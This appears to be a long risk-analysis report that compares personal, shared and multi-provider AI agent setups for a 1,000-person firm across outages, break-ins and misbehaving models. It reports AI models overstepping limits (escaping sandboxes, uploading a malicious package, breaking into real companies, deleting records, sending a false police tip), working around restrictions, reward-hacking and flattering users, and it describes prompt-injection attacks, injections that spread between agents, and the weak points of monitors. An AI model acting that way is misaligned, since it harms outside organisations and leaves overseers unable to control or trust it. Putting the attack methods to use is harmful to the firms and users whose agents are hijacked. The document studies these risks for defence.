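Switching between services still helps when their failures overlap. If ChatGPT and Claude failed independently, at the rates the companies publish, both would be down together for only about 11 minutes a year. On 3 September alone, both had trouble for at least 34 minutes, about three years' worth of that expected overlap. But even if 10% of ChatGPT's downtime coincided with Claude's, far more than if they failed independently, a firm that could switch immediately would lose only about three hours a year, compared with 32 on ChatGPT alone. Most outages don't hit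 several services at once, though switching does little when they do, as *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) points out.

### What an outage does to arrangements A, B and C

To apply the events of 3 September to the firm of 1,000, suppose that C divides its people equally among Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Suppose also that each confirmed outage was total, that ChatGPT's ended with the fix at 15:17, and that Gemini kept working. These assumptions overstate the damage at the first three services, since many requests still succeeded.

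| Arrangement | People without an assistant at some point | Person-hours without an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, on Grok | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| A or B, on Claude | 1,000 | About 2,800 |
| A or B, on ChatGPT | 1,000 | About 570 |
| A or B, on Gemini | 0 | 0 |
| C, no switching | 750 | About 1,700 |
| C, everyone can switch | 0, if Gemini has room for all | 0 |

If people can't switch providers, C's loss equals the average of the four single-provider results. Spreading people over several providers makes a complete stop less likely, but it doesn't reduce the expected hours of downtime unless people can move to a service that still works. A firm in arrangement A could get much of that reduction by keeping one tested backup, without permanently moving 750 people off its best model.

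Tauschek advises firms to test the backup model on real prompts, tools and safety rules before they need it, and to keep its credentials and contracts active. A different model may misread instructions written for the first one. Tauschek also advises using short time limits and a circuit breaker, which is software that stops sending requests to a failing service, so that the firm's own agents don't add to the overload.

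The backup should also avoid the first provider's dependencies. A firm that chose Claude and Grok on 2 September would have seen both fail the next morning, even though they come from different companies. Suppliers don't always publish where each service runs, so a firm may have to ask for this information in its contract.

An outage at the provider stops everyone in B just as it does in A, but B recovers more slowly because its agents have less spare capacity. After an outage as long as Claude's, 41 shared agents would need nearly eight hours to clear the backlog, while personal assistants could catch up within minutes. B can also have small outages of its own. If one agent's login expires, 25 people can't use it instead of one, though a central team may fix the problem sooner than a single employee would.

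For most office work, losing agents for a morning does little direct damage. At 3% use, the 2,800 person-hours on Claude include only about 85 hours of agent work, much of which can wait until the afternoon. The figure would be many times higher for a firm whose agents answer customers or run its software. People who no longer know how to do the work by hand would have no fallback.

Tasks that an outage interrupts halfway can do more lasting damage. In either A or B, the firm would have about 30 tasks in progress at any moment. If an agent sends a payment but loses its connection before recording it, it could pay again when it restarts. Tauschek proposes saving progress outside the provider's systems and designing actions so that repeating one has no further effect. For a payment, the agent can attach a unique reference number that the bank accepts only once.

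## What one break-in reaches when agents are shared

A break-in lets an outsider do whatever the agent can do, whereas an outage makes the agent unavailable for a few hours. Merging assistants gives the outsider more to use, because a shared agent holds permissions for everyone it serves. It also reads everyone's incoming mail and documents, so outsiders have more ways to reach it.

### Why a shared agent is a different target

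Prompt injection is the attack most specific to agents. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives these instructions and its user's request as text, and it can't reliably tell which to obey. McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that the agent then acts with the user's privileges and the user never sees the attack. The article cites a test of 12 defences in which human attackers got past all of them.

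An agent can leak data this way if it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. A personal assistant may lack one of these abilities because its owner doesn't need it. A shared agent usually has all three, because at least one of its users needs each of them.

A shared agent can also use one user's authority to act for another, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose the agent holds a payroll login because one of its 25 users runs payroll. If a colleague asks it to compare salaries, it may use that login to fetch the figures. An instruction hidden in an email to the colleague could make it do the same.

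Prompt injection makes merging look worse than it did in the earlier comparison of 1,000 separate tools with one merged system, where fewer systems meant fewer failures. The number of malicious emails and documents that reach a firm depends mainly on how many people work there, not on how many agents it runs. If ten of them succeed each year, they expose ten people's access in arrangement A and 250 people's in B, where each hijacked agent serves 25. Merging then multiplies the average loss by 25 and also makes the worst years worse. To keep the average loss the same, the shared agents would have to resist 24 of every 25 attacks that would succeed against a personal assistant.

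Salesforce, whose software many companies use for customer records, had a flaw of this kind in Agentforce, its platform for building agents. In September 2025 the security company Noma described how an outsider could plant instructions through a public enquiry form, without a password. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could send customer records to an outside address. The attack could reach any record the agent could read. Noma had told Salesforce about the flaw in late July, and Salesforce blocked the route about six weeks later. Noma's researchers demonstrated the attack but didn't report any real victims.

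### Stolen tokens at Drift and Klue

In the largest documented thefts, the attackers didn't have to fool an agent. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records. Its maker, Salesloft, held an access token for each connection. An access token is a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

ITPro's *Salesloft Drift hackers had access to company GitHub account for months* describes the security firm Mandiant's reconstruction of the attack. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where companies store program code. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group, they used the tokens to export large volumes of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. SecurityWeek's *Salesloft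 GitHub Account Compromised Months Before Salesforce Attack* reports that they were looking for cloud keys and passwords, which could give them access to more systems. Their victims included security companies such as CyberArk and Rubrik.

Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all the tokens on 20 August, according to an alert from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi. The exports had begun 12 days earlier, and the attackers may have been inside Salesloft's GitHub account as early as March. A Google analyst told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims. The victims could have given Drift narrower access, but they could not protect the tokens that Salesloft stored.

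In June 2026 attackers did much the same to Klue, an AI platform that gathers information about competitors for sales teams and has 500 customers, according to Martin. The attackers got in through an old login left over from an abandoned prototype, according to VPNCentral's *Klue breach exposes Salesforce CRM data through stolen OAuth tokens*, which cites Huntress, a security company that was among the victims. They used the login to add code that collected customers' tokens.

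Klue noticed the attack on 12 June, a day after it began. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) reports that by the time Klue alerted its customers on 13 June, the attackers already had tokens for Salesforce and the sales software Gong, and had started querying both. Extortion emails began to arrive on 16 June, according to SOCRadar's *Klue Breach*.

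Neither Salesloft nor Klue seems to have published a total cost. Customers bear much of it, because they have to replace credentials and search their logs. If each of Drift's 700 known victims spent 100 hours on this at $100 an hour, the clean-up would cost $7 million. The hours are a guess, and the total excludes extortion payments and losses from any later use of the stolen passwords.

### A poisoned shared library

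Firms with no agent or supplier in common can still use the same software. LiteLLM is a free program that lets other software call models from many providers, so it often handles the access keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, LiteLLM's build system had automatically installed a version of Trivy that the same attackers had tampered with.

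The malicious versions copied passwords, cloud keys and AI providers' keys from the machines that installed them. A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. Integrity360 reports that the code kept multiplying on a computer at the company FutureSearch until the computer crashed, which led researchers there to investigate. That was 56 minutes after the second version appeared, and PyPI, the public collection of Python software, blocked downloads nearly two hours after that.

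Accounts of how long the malicious versions were available range from 40 minutes to almost three hours. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites one count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes.

The security company CloudSEK later linked the attack to more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated build pipelines. Those figures probably overstate LiteLLM's part, because CloudSEK describes them as reconstructed exposure, not confirmed break-ins, and a rival, SOCRadar, attributes most of the organisations to the earlier Trivy attack. Corgea (2026) cites a separate count of 78,330 secrets stolen from 2,186 organisations, covering the attackers' whole campaign from 19 to 24 March.

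### When a personal assistant is the weak point

Attackers can often get into a personal agent more easily than a shared one, but they usually reach only one person's data. OECD's *Agent AI Causes Data Breach by Leaking Sensitive User Information* (2026) records a case in which Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, read hidden instructions on a web page and leaked a user's one-time password. Attackers could also directly take over at least 15,000 of the OpenClaw copies that were open to the internet. Each copy holds one owner's data, but a thief can write a program that goes through all 15,000, so separate copies give limited protection when they share the same security flaw.

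The damage from a personal assistant also depends on what its owner lets it do. Choda (2026), in *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026*, describes an employee of the cloud company Vercel who signed up for a consumer AI office suite with a work Google account and gave it full access. Attackers broke into Context.ai, the start-up that made the suite. They then used the employee's account to reach Vercel's internal systems and read secrets belonging to some of Vercel's customers.

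Context.ai stored its users' tokens together, as Salesloft did. Arcade, which sells software for managing agents' permissions, explains that an agent working while its user is away needs a token that is always available, so suppliers keep the tokens on their own servers. Suppliers also ask for broad access because they don't know in advance which tools each user will want.

If the supplier keeps the credentials for all 1,000 assistants in one database, a thief who copies it gets every set, so arrangement A is no better than B against this kind of break-in. That holds even if each assistant uses only its owner's credentials and the firm believes the sets are separate.

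### The attacker's choice

Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who can either break into a shared system or attack one separate target. The symbols are:

- K, the number of agents that depend on the shared system
- M, the harm per agent from a break-in there
- c, the cost of breaking into the shared system
- Π, the penalty the attacker expects from arrest or retaliation after such a large attack
- c′, the cost of attacking one separate target
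- v, the harm from that smaller attack
- λ, how much the attacker values each dollar of harm

The attacker gains λMK − c − Π from the shared system and λv − c′ from the separate target. The shared system is therefore the better choice once K exceeds

K* = (c + Π − c′ + λv)/(λM)

If c is $2 million, Π is $1 million, c′ is $10,000, v is $50,000, M is $1,000 and λ is 1, then K* is $3,040,000/$1,000, or 3,040 agents.

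The firm of 1,000 falls below that threshold by itself, but its supplier probably exceeds it, because 4,000 agents depend on a single database if it holds the tokens of four such firms. Moving from A to B doesn't change the result if M rises in proportion. Each of the forty agents then accounts for $25,000 of harm, and the threshold becomes 122 agents, which serve about the same 3,040 people.

Security spending raises the threshold K* by 1,000 agents for every extra $1 million it adds to the attacker's cost of breaking in, and neglect lowers it. Klue's attackers needed only a forgotten login, which must have cost them far less than $2 million. If c were $200,000 and Π were $100,000, the threshold would be 340 agents, and the firm's own shared system would be worth attacking.

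The model understates the risk of separate agents because it allows the attacker only one separate target. An attacker who could hit 100 of them at the same cost each would gain $4 million, and the shared system would be the better target only above 7,000 agents. Automation makes such campaigns easier. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) reports that attackers have been using AI-assisted tools to work faster. That lowers the cost of attacking both shared and separate systems, so it isn't clear which it makes more attractive.

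Above the threshold, attackers also put more effort into breaking into a larger fleet. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker keeps raising the probability of success until more effort is no longer worthwhile. That probability is proportional to K until it reaches 100%. Within that range, doubling the fleet doubles both the chance of a break-in and the harm from it, so the expected loss quadruples.

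### Why past incidents may understate the worst case

Nagaraj and Lee also distinguish attackers who want money from attackers who want disruption. The first group is larger and avoids targets that would bring governments after it, so it produces most recorded incidents. The second group cares much less about cost. The threshold in the example falls from 3,040 agents to 249 when λ is 10 and Π is zero.

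Suppose a disruptive attack on the shared system happens in 1% of years and does more damage than any theft. The worst 1% of years are then the years with disruptive attacks, however many thefts there are. But a 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no such attack, so an analyst who used it to estimate the worst case would be relying almost entirely on data about thefts.

Drift and Klue fit this account only partly. Klue's attackers wanted money and chose a shared system anyway, so past incidents are some evidence of how often shared systems get attacked. They are weaker evidence of how much damage an attack could do, because both groups of attackers mainly copied data. Where a token also allowed changes, someone with the same access could have deleted or altered records at many organisations in the same week.

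The worst case has a precedent in ordinary software. In 2017 attackers used an update to a Ukrainian accounting program to release NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world. But one or two such events are far too few to estimate a probability for AI agents.

### How a break-in spreads between agents

A hijacked agent can pass hidden instructions to other agents. McKerchar ranks injected instructions by how far they spread. The mildest disappear when the session ends, while others stay in the agent's memory and return every time that memory loads. The most serious reach other agents, either in direct messages or through storage that many agents read.

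Let b be the number of other agents that each compromised agent infects on average. If b is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and one infection leads to 1/(1 − b) infected agents in total, counting the first. If b is above 1, the attack can take off. The share S of a large fleet that it then reaches satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−bS)

An agent escapes infection only if no infected agent infects it. When a share S of the fleet is infected, each agent receives bS infections on average, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−bS).

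| Average infections per agent, b | Result in a large fleet |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 agents on average |
| 0.8 | 5 agents on average |
| 1.2 | 31% of the fleet, if the attack takes off |
| 1.5 | 58% of the fleet, if it takes off |
| 2 | 80% of the fleet, if it takes off |
| 3 | 94% of the fleet, if it takes off |

For example, suppose each assistant in arrangement A writes to files that ten colleagues' assistants read. If a hidden instruction works on one reader in 20, b is 0.5 and the attack soon dies out. If it works on one in five, b is 2 and the attack can reach about 800 of the 1,000 assistants. A modest improvement in the attacker's wording could therefore greatly increase the damage.

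At b = 2, an infection that starts with a random agent has a 20% chance of dying out early. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker can avoid this by starting with a well-connected agent. A shared agent is a good place to start because it reads and writes for 25 people. Even at b = 0.5, two infected agents in B expose about 50 people's access, compared with two people's in A. The firm can limit the spread by giving each cell its own credentials and storage.

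Arrangement C could greatly limit the attack if the instruction works on only one of the four models. If each assistant's contacts are also spread evenly over the models, b falls from 2 to 0.5 and the attack dies out. C gives no protection if the instruction works on all four.

So far, attacks that spread by themselves between agents seem to exist mainly in demonstrations, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a hidden instruction spreading this way through a company's agents. McKerchar judges that the best-known examples of prompt injection in general are still researchers' tests, and that no large company has yet suffered a catastrophe from it. But he cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

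Ordinary malicious software went further in September 2025, when a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages in npm, a public collection of JavaScript software. The LiteLLM attackers also used stolen credentials to move from one tool to the next, although they probably directed some of the steps themselves. Agents hold the same kind of credentials, so an attacker could combine the two methods.

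### Whether central teams defend better

The earlier case for having specialists maintain one system also applies to break-ins, and the LiteLLM attack supports it. LiteLLM's official packaged version was unaffected because its developers had specified the exact version of every component. Willison cites a count of 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which had version settings that would have let the malicious versions in. A central team can also turn on protections once for everyone. McKerchar notes that most agent software has a sandbox to limit what the agent can access, but leaves it off by default.

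Central teams can also respond very quickly. Northflank, which hosts other companies' software, had a break-in in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026) reports that its engineers reviewed an alert within a minute and made a first repair 18 minutes later. Northflank still told customers to assume that the intruder had read all the secrets they stored there, and some customers reported that strangers were using their AI keys.

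Three other suppliers disclosed break-ins within about a month. Allam (2026) reports in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker read the stored secrets of some customers of Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies. At WorkOS, which supplies software infrastructure, the intruder was an AI agent that left its isolated environment while a researcher was testing it, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026). At Defang, which helps customers deploy software, an intruder got in through a test application that had more permissions than it needed. The intruder obtained Defang's production credentials, some of which also gave access to customers' code and cloud accounts (Defang, 2026).

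| Shared system | Time before someone noticed or acted | What the intruder had by then |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About an hour | Secrets from machines that installed it |
| Klue | 1 day | Customers' tokens |
| WorkOS | 5 days | Customer records |
| Defang | 11 days | Production credentials and the main database |
| Drift | 12 days after the exports began | Data from at least 700 organisations |

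As with cloud outages, suppliers publish failures that the owners of private systems rarely disclose, so these cases don't show that central teams are worse. But they do show that fast detection helps less against copying than against slower kinds of damage, since an intruder can copy a database of tokens in minutes. Nagaraj and Lee add that if an attacker's total effort is fixed, better detection can shift more of it towards irreversible harm.

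Central defence is therefore most convincing when it prevents break-ins, for instance by removing old logins and unneeded permissions. As with updates, though, the firm can get that benefit without merging its assistants. To justify B on security grounds, its specialists would have to protect forty agents better than 1,000 assistants by enough to outweigh the larger loss from each break-in. Filters alone don't appear able to stop 24 in 25 prompt injection attacks.

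### What a break-in does to arrangements A, B and C

The table shows how many people's access each break-in would expose in the firm of 1,000. It assumes that each supplier stores its customers' logins together. The last row also assumes that b is 2 in both A and B.

| Break-in | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction hijacks one agent | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Ten such attacks succeed in a year | 10 | 250 | 10 |
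| A thief copies one supplier's store of logins | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Attackers poison a library in the agents' software | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 to 1,000 |
| A hidden instruction spreads by itself | About 800 | About 800 | From 2 to about 800, depending on how many models it works on |

B is clearly worse than A when attackers take over agents one at a time. When they go through the supplier or the software, B does no worse than A and may recover faster, because the firm must replace 40 sets of logins instead of 1,000. C does best in most rows. But if all the suppliers are equally secure, using four of them makes thefts smaller and more frequent without lowering the average loss, as with faults in the models.

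The firm can also change how its agents hold logins. If a shared agent used only the current user's login for each task, one hijacking would expose much less than 25 people's access, although the agent's memory would still mix their material. McKerchar recommends keeping logins out of the agent altogether, in a separate program that makes only a fixed set of requests on the agent's behalf. A hijacked agent could still misuse those requests during the attack, but the attacker couldn't steal the logins for later use.

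## What one misaligned model or agent reaches

Unlike a hijacked agent, which does what an outsider wants, a misaligned agent uses the access its owners gave it to do harm that nobody asked for. How many people it can affect depends on where the behaviour comes from. Merging instances exposes no additional people if the behaviour comes from the underlying model, because every instance already has it. But if the behaviour arises in one instance, merging exposes everyone who shares that instance.

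### Flaws in the model and flaws in one instance

Many flaws enter a model during training, which rewards it for completing tasks. If the model can complete some tasks by cheating, training rewards the cheating too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 sets of exercises that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It had not misbehaved to this degree before that training. Every copy of the resulting model would have had this tendency, whoever was using it.

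A developer who notices such a flaw early can remove it without losing much work. In February 2026, Anthropic saw a model in training write notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it went back to an earlier version, discarding three days of training. If Anthropic had released the model with the flaw, it would have reached every customer.

A flaw in one instance comes from that instance's own instructions, memory or context. Suppose a manager approves one refund, but an agent stores a note that the manager approves all refunds. The agent may then pay every later claim, while another agent with the same weights but without the note would not.

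The two kinds of flaw can combine, as Anthropic found in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In one exercise, its model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden data. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation.

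Researchers later showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps, without the earlier context. Those instances were much more likely to recognise a real system, so the context built up during the run probably contributed to the mistake. But when the researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, which points to a flaw in the model as well.

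Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same real company in four separate runs of one exercise. The company shared a name with the fictional target, and the model assumed that this made it a permitted target. The instances worked separately but made the same mistake because they had the same weights and prompt.

Instructions can cause either kind of problem, depending on whether they are one person's settings or a product's standing instructions.

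### What merging changes

The table shows how many people's work or access each flaw exposes in the firm of 1,000.

| Source of the behaviour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flaw that shows in all its work | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Error in a product's standing instructions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Model flaw that shows in one rare task | 1 each time | 25 each time | 1 each time |
| False note in one instance's memory | 1 | 25 | 1 |
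| Long task that goes wrong in one instance | 1 | Up to 25 | 1 |

The figures for C assume that the other three models don't share the flaw, which is doubtful for some flaws because different models often make the same mistakes.

Merging agents makes little difference to the damage from a model flaw only when the flaw appears in every instance at once. A flaw that appears in only one task in 100,000 does its damage through one instance at a time, and in B that instance holds credentials for 25 people. Merging therefore makes each occurrence worse, as it does for a flaw that began in the instance.

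How much merging raises the average number of people affected by flaws in memory depends on how bad notes get in. If every store is equally likely to acquire one, whatever its size, the average is the same in A and B. But if each person's work is equally likely to add one, merging multiplies the average by 25, as it does for prompt injection. The true figure is probably in between, because 25 people have more chances to notice a bad note, and correcting it once helps all of them.

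### Changes that reached everyone

A 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how quickly a fault in a shared model reaches users. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery.

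Before the release, users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the older version, which took about a day.

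Late on 7 July 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, changed code that fed instructions to Grok's public account on X. According to xAI's apology, the change restored old instructions to be blunt and to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the problem the next morning and switched off the account's replies that afternoon, about 16 hours after the change. The company stressed that the underlying model was not the cause.

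If all the firm's assistants had run on either system, A and B would have fared equally badly. A staged release would have helped the firm only if the provider offered one.

Customers may not know that a provider has changed anything. Fortune (2026) reports that developers complained after Anthropic quietly made changes to Claude Code that they said made it worse. In June 2026 Anthropic was also criticized for a restriction under which a model still answered some requests but did so less effectively, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic chose to make both changes, so neither is an example of misalignment. But they reached customers the same way a misaligned model would, and a firm whose agents suddenly did worse work would have had trouble finding out why.

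### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of misbehaviour outside a simulation. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents where a model had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

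The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In that time, one instance of Mythos 5 entered a security company's database using login details from one of the 15 systems that had installed the model's package. One instance of Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, as is standard for this kind of evaluation.

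The UK AI Security Institute separately gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, again without those safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

How often such incidents happen depends heavily on what one divides by.

| Runs counted | Runs with an incident | Rate |
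|---|---|---|
| UK tests with internet access | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Anthropic's cyber tests that could have reached the internet | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts that a first scan flagged for signs of internet access | 7 of 9.2 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts scanned | 7 of 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

The lowest rate is the least informative, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system. The UK rate comes from a very small sample of one model, and the two organisations used different thresholds for what counted.

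Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the milder, more varied cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a token or fee requirement that protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

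Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a police page about an unsolved murder, the model claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

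Anthropic attributes most of the milder cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Several Anthropic models did this, including Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, so the tendency probably comes from training rather than from one instance's circumstances. The gap in Haiku's instructions, by contrast, would have affected any model given those instructions.

Other companies have had similar incidents, and Anthropic's record may look worse partly because Anthropic publishes more. Bot Mutiny also reports that Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites by guessing during a test in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only after a newspaper approached it.

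### How a low rate becomes a steady count

The firm's agents take about 3,000 actions an hour between them, or 24,000 in an eight-hour day. The expected number of harmful actions is simply

harmful actions per day = rate per action × actions per day

| Assumed rate | Per day | Per year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 60 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.024 | 6 |

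At a rate of one in 100,000, the firm would have about 60 harmful actions a year, or one every four working days. If they were independent, the yearly count would usually be between about 45 and 75. The expected count is the same in A and B because the agents do the same work, but each harmful action in B can reach more people's data.

Monitoring of real use gives some idea of plausible rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in under 0.01% of its outputs and transferred data without authorisation in under 0.0002%. If each action takes one output, the firm would have fewer than 600 cases of the first kind a year and fewer than 12 of the second. These figures include only what the monitoring caught, and many of the cases may have been harmless.

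Rates from stress tests are much higher, and a firm can't use them in this way. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios. The firm's 240 hours of agent work a day amount to about 3,300 tasks of average length. Multiplying those by 3.1% gives about 100 violations a day, but that result is meaningless because Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox in the test. The 3.1% is the rate at which the model misbehaves when it has such an opportunity, and most office tasks don't offer one. The rate in ordinary work is closer to

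share of tasks that offer the opportunity × rate when the opportunity arises

The firm should expect two or three violations a year if one task in 10,000 offers a similar opportunity, and about 260 if one in 100 does. Nobody seems to have measured that share for office work, and it would depend on how carefully each firm sets up its agents.

Stress tests are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Mythos 5 scored 39% on the test in which Mythos 5.2 scored 3.1%, so the newer model is probably safer in practice too, though perhaps not by the same factor. In Anthropic's simulated version of the July incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. But those two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic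 is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

### Why work that looks normal hides the fault

A misaligned agent keeps working, unlike one that is down, and most of what it produces may be good. In Anthropic's case studies of simulated misbehaviour, some agents altered records and mislabelled transcripts, actions a colleague could easily mistake for routine work.

| Case | Time to notice | What happened next |
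|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 3 days | OpenAI restored the old version within about 2 days |
| Grok's extremist posts | Less than a day | xAI switched off the replies the same day |
| False police tip | 72 days | Anthropic told the police 9 days later |
| January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months | Anthropic notified those affected |

The faults that reached the most people were discovered fastest, because millions of users read the output. The false tip went to a spam folder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it. The police did not know about it until Anthropic told them.

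A fault can also reach many people and stay hidden. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, which Anthropic intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests for about 50,000 contractors. Their work continued normally across about 133 million exchanges. This was an operator's mistake and not misalignment, but it removed a protection that the company would have relied on to spot misuse.

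Automatic monitors help, but their warnings are hard to use when faults are rare. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one task in 1,000, while real misbehaviour occurs in one task in a million. The firm would get about three false alarms a day, and about 1,000 for each real case. Staff could easily stop taking the alarms seriously. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed exercises as false positives.

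### When the correction stops everyone's work

When someone finds a flaw in a shared model, the safest response may be to stop everything that uses it. After finding the cases it reported in October 2026, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong, until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

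Earlier corrections had also disrupted work. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and stopped higher-risk parts of training for several weeks. In April it had frozen all changes to its training exercises for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It found problems in over 10% of the exercises, but the people responsible for the others also had to wait to make changes.

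If a flaw forces the firm to stop using one model for ten working days, it loses all 2,400 hours of agent work in A or B, and 600 hours in C, or fewer if people can switch to another model. If everyone saved their tasks until the agents came back, the 41 shared agents would need about 27 working days to clear the backlog, while personal assistants would need less than three hours. In practice, people would do the urgent work by hand and drop some of the rest.

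Correcting a flaw in one instance is a much smaller step in A. A person who becomes suspicious can switch off their assistant without inconveniencing anyone else. In B, that person has to persuade whoever runs the shared agent to switch it off, and 24 colleagues lose it too. Some may object, particularly if it has worked well for them.

The firm can sometimes withdraw one ability instead of stopping the agents, as Anthropic did with internet access. For example, the firm might let them draft payments but not send them. A new filter is another option, but it also applies to everyone. If it wrongly blocked one task in 200, it would stop about 17 of the firm's tasks a day.

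### Whether fewer agents are easier to watch

The argument for merging is that a small team can log forty agents, compare their behaviour and correct them, while a thousand owners will do this badly or not at all. Some evidence suggests that owners supervise poorly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Many of those actions were probably fine, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic concluded that asking for permission each time was a fallible safeguard.

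Anthropic now relies more on limits outside the model. Its reasoning, as summarised by InfoQ (2026), is that training and instructions influence what a model does, but only the model's computing environment can set a hard limit on what it can reach. For this reason, Anthropic is moving its internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure. It also found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the 2026 incidents.

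The scan of 481 million transcripts, which no group of individual owners could have done, is the best evidence for central logging. But someone still has to search the records. The January break-in went unnoticed in Anthropic's records until August because nobody had looked in the right place. For evaluations, the company had generally run automatic reviews on only a sample of transcripts.

These examples also support central logging more than they support merging. The transcripts came from huge numbers of separate instances. A firm in arrangement A could send the logs of all 1,000 assistants to one team and apply the same monitors to each. Merging might make the logs harder to read, because each one would mix 25 people's tasks and a reviewer would have to work out who had asked for what.

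Isolating agents can make them harder to monitor in any arrangement. The news site Forkast reports that the boundaries that contain an agent can also keep a company's ordinary security software from monitoring the agent's activity. A central team has an advantage over individual owners here because it could build a replacement for that software once.

Merging helps most with correcting memory, since the team has forty stores to check instead of 1,000. Separate instances are more useful for comparing behaviour. If one of 1,000 assistants starts approving unusual refunds, it stands out from the other 999. This comparison doesn't reveal a flaw in the model they share, because all the copies behave alike. To find such a flaw, the firm can give a sample of tasks to a different model and have a person examine the cases where the answers differ. It could do that in A or B without moving anyone to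 a second provider.

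## How finely to divide a fleet

A firm can divide a shared fleet into cells, each serving some of the 1,000 people, so that a failure in one cell leaves the others working. But each split reduces the saving from sharing, because a cell that can't use other cells' idle agents needs more spare ones of its own.

### What a cell is

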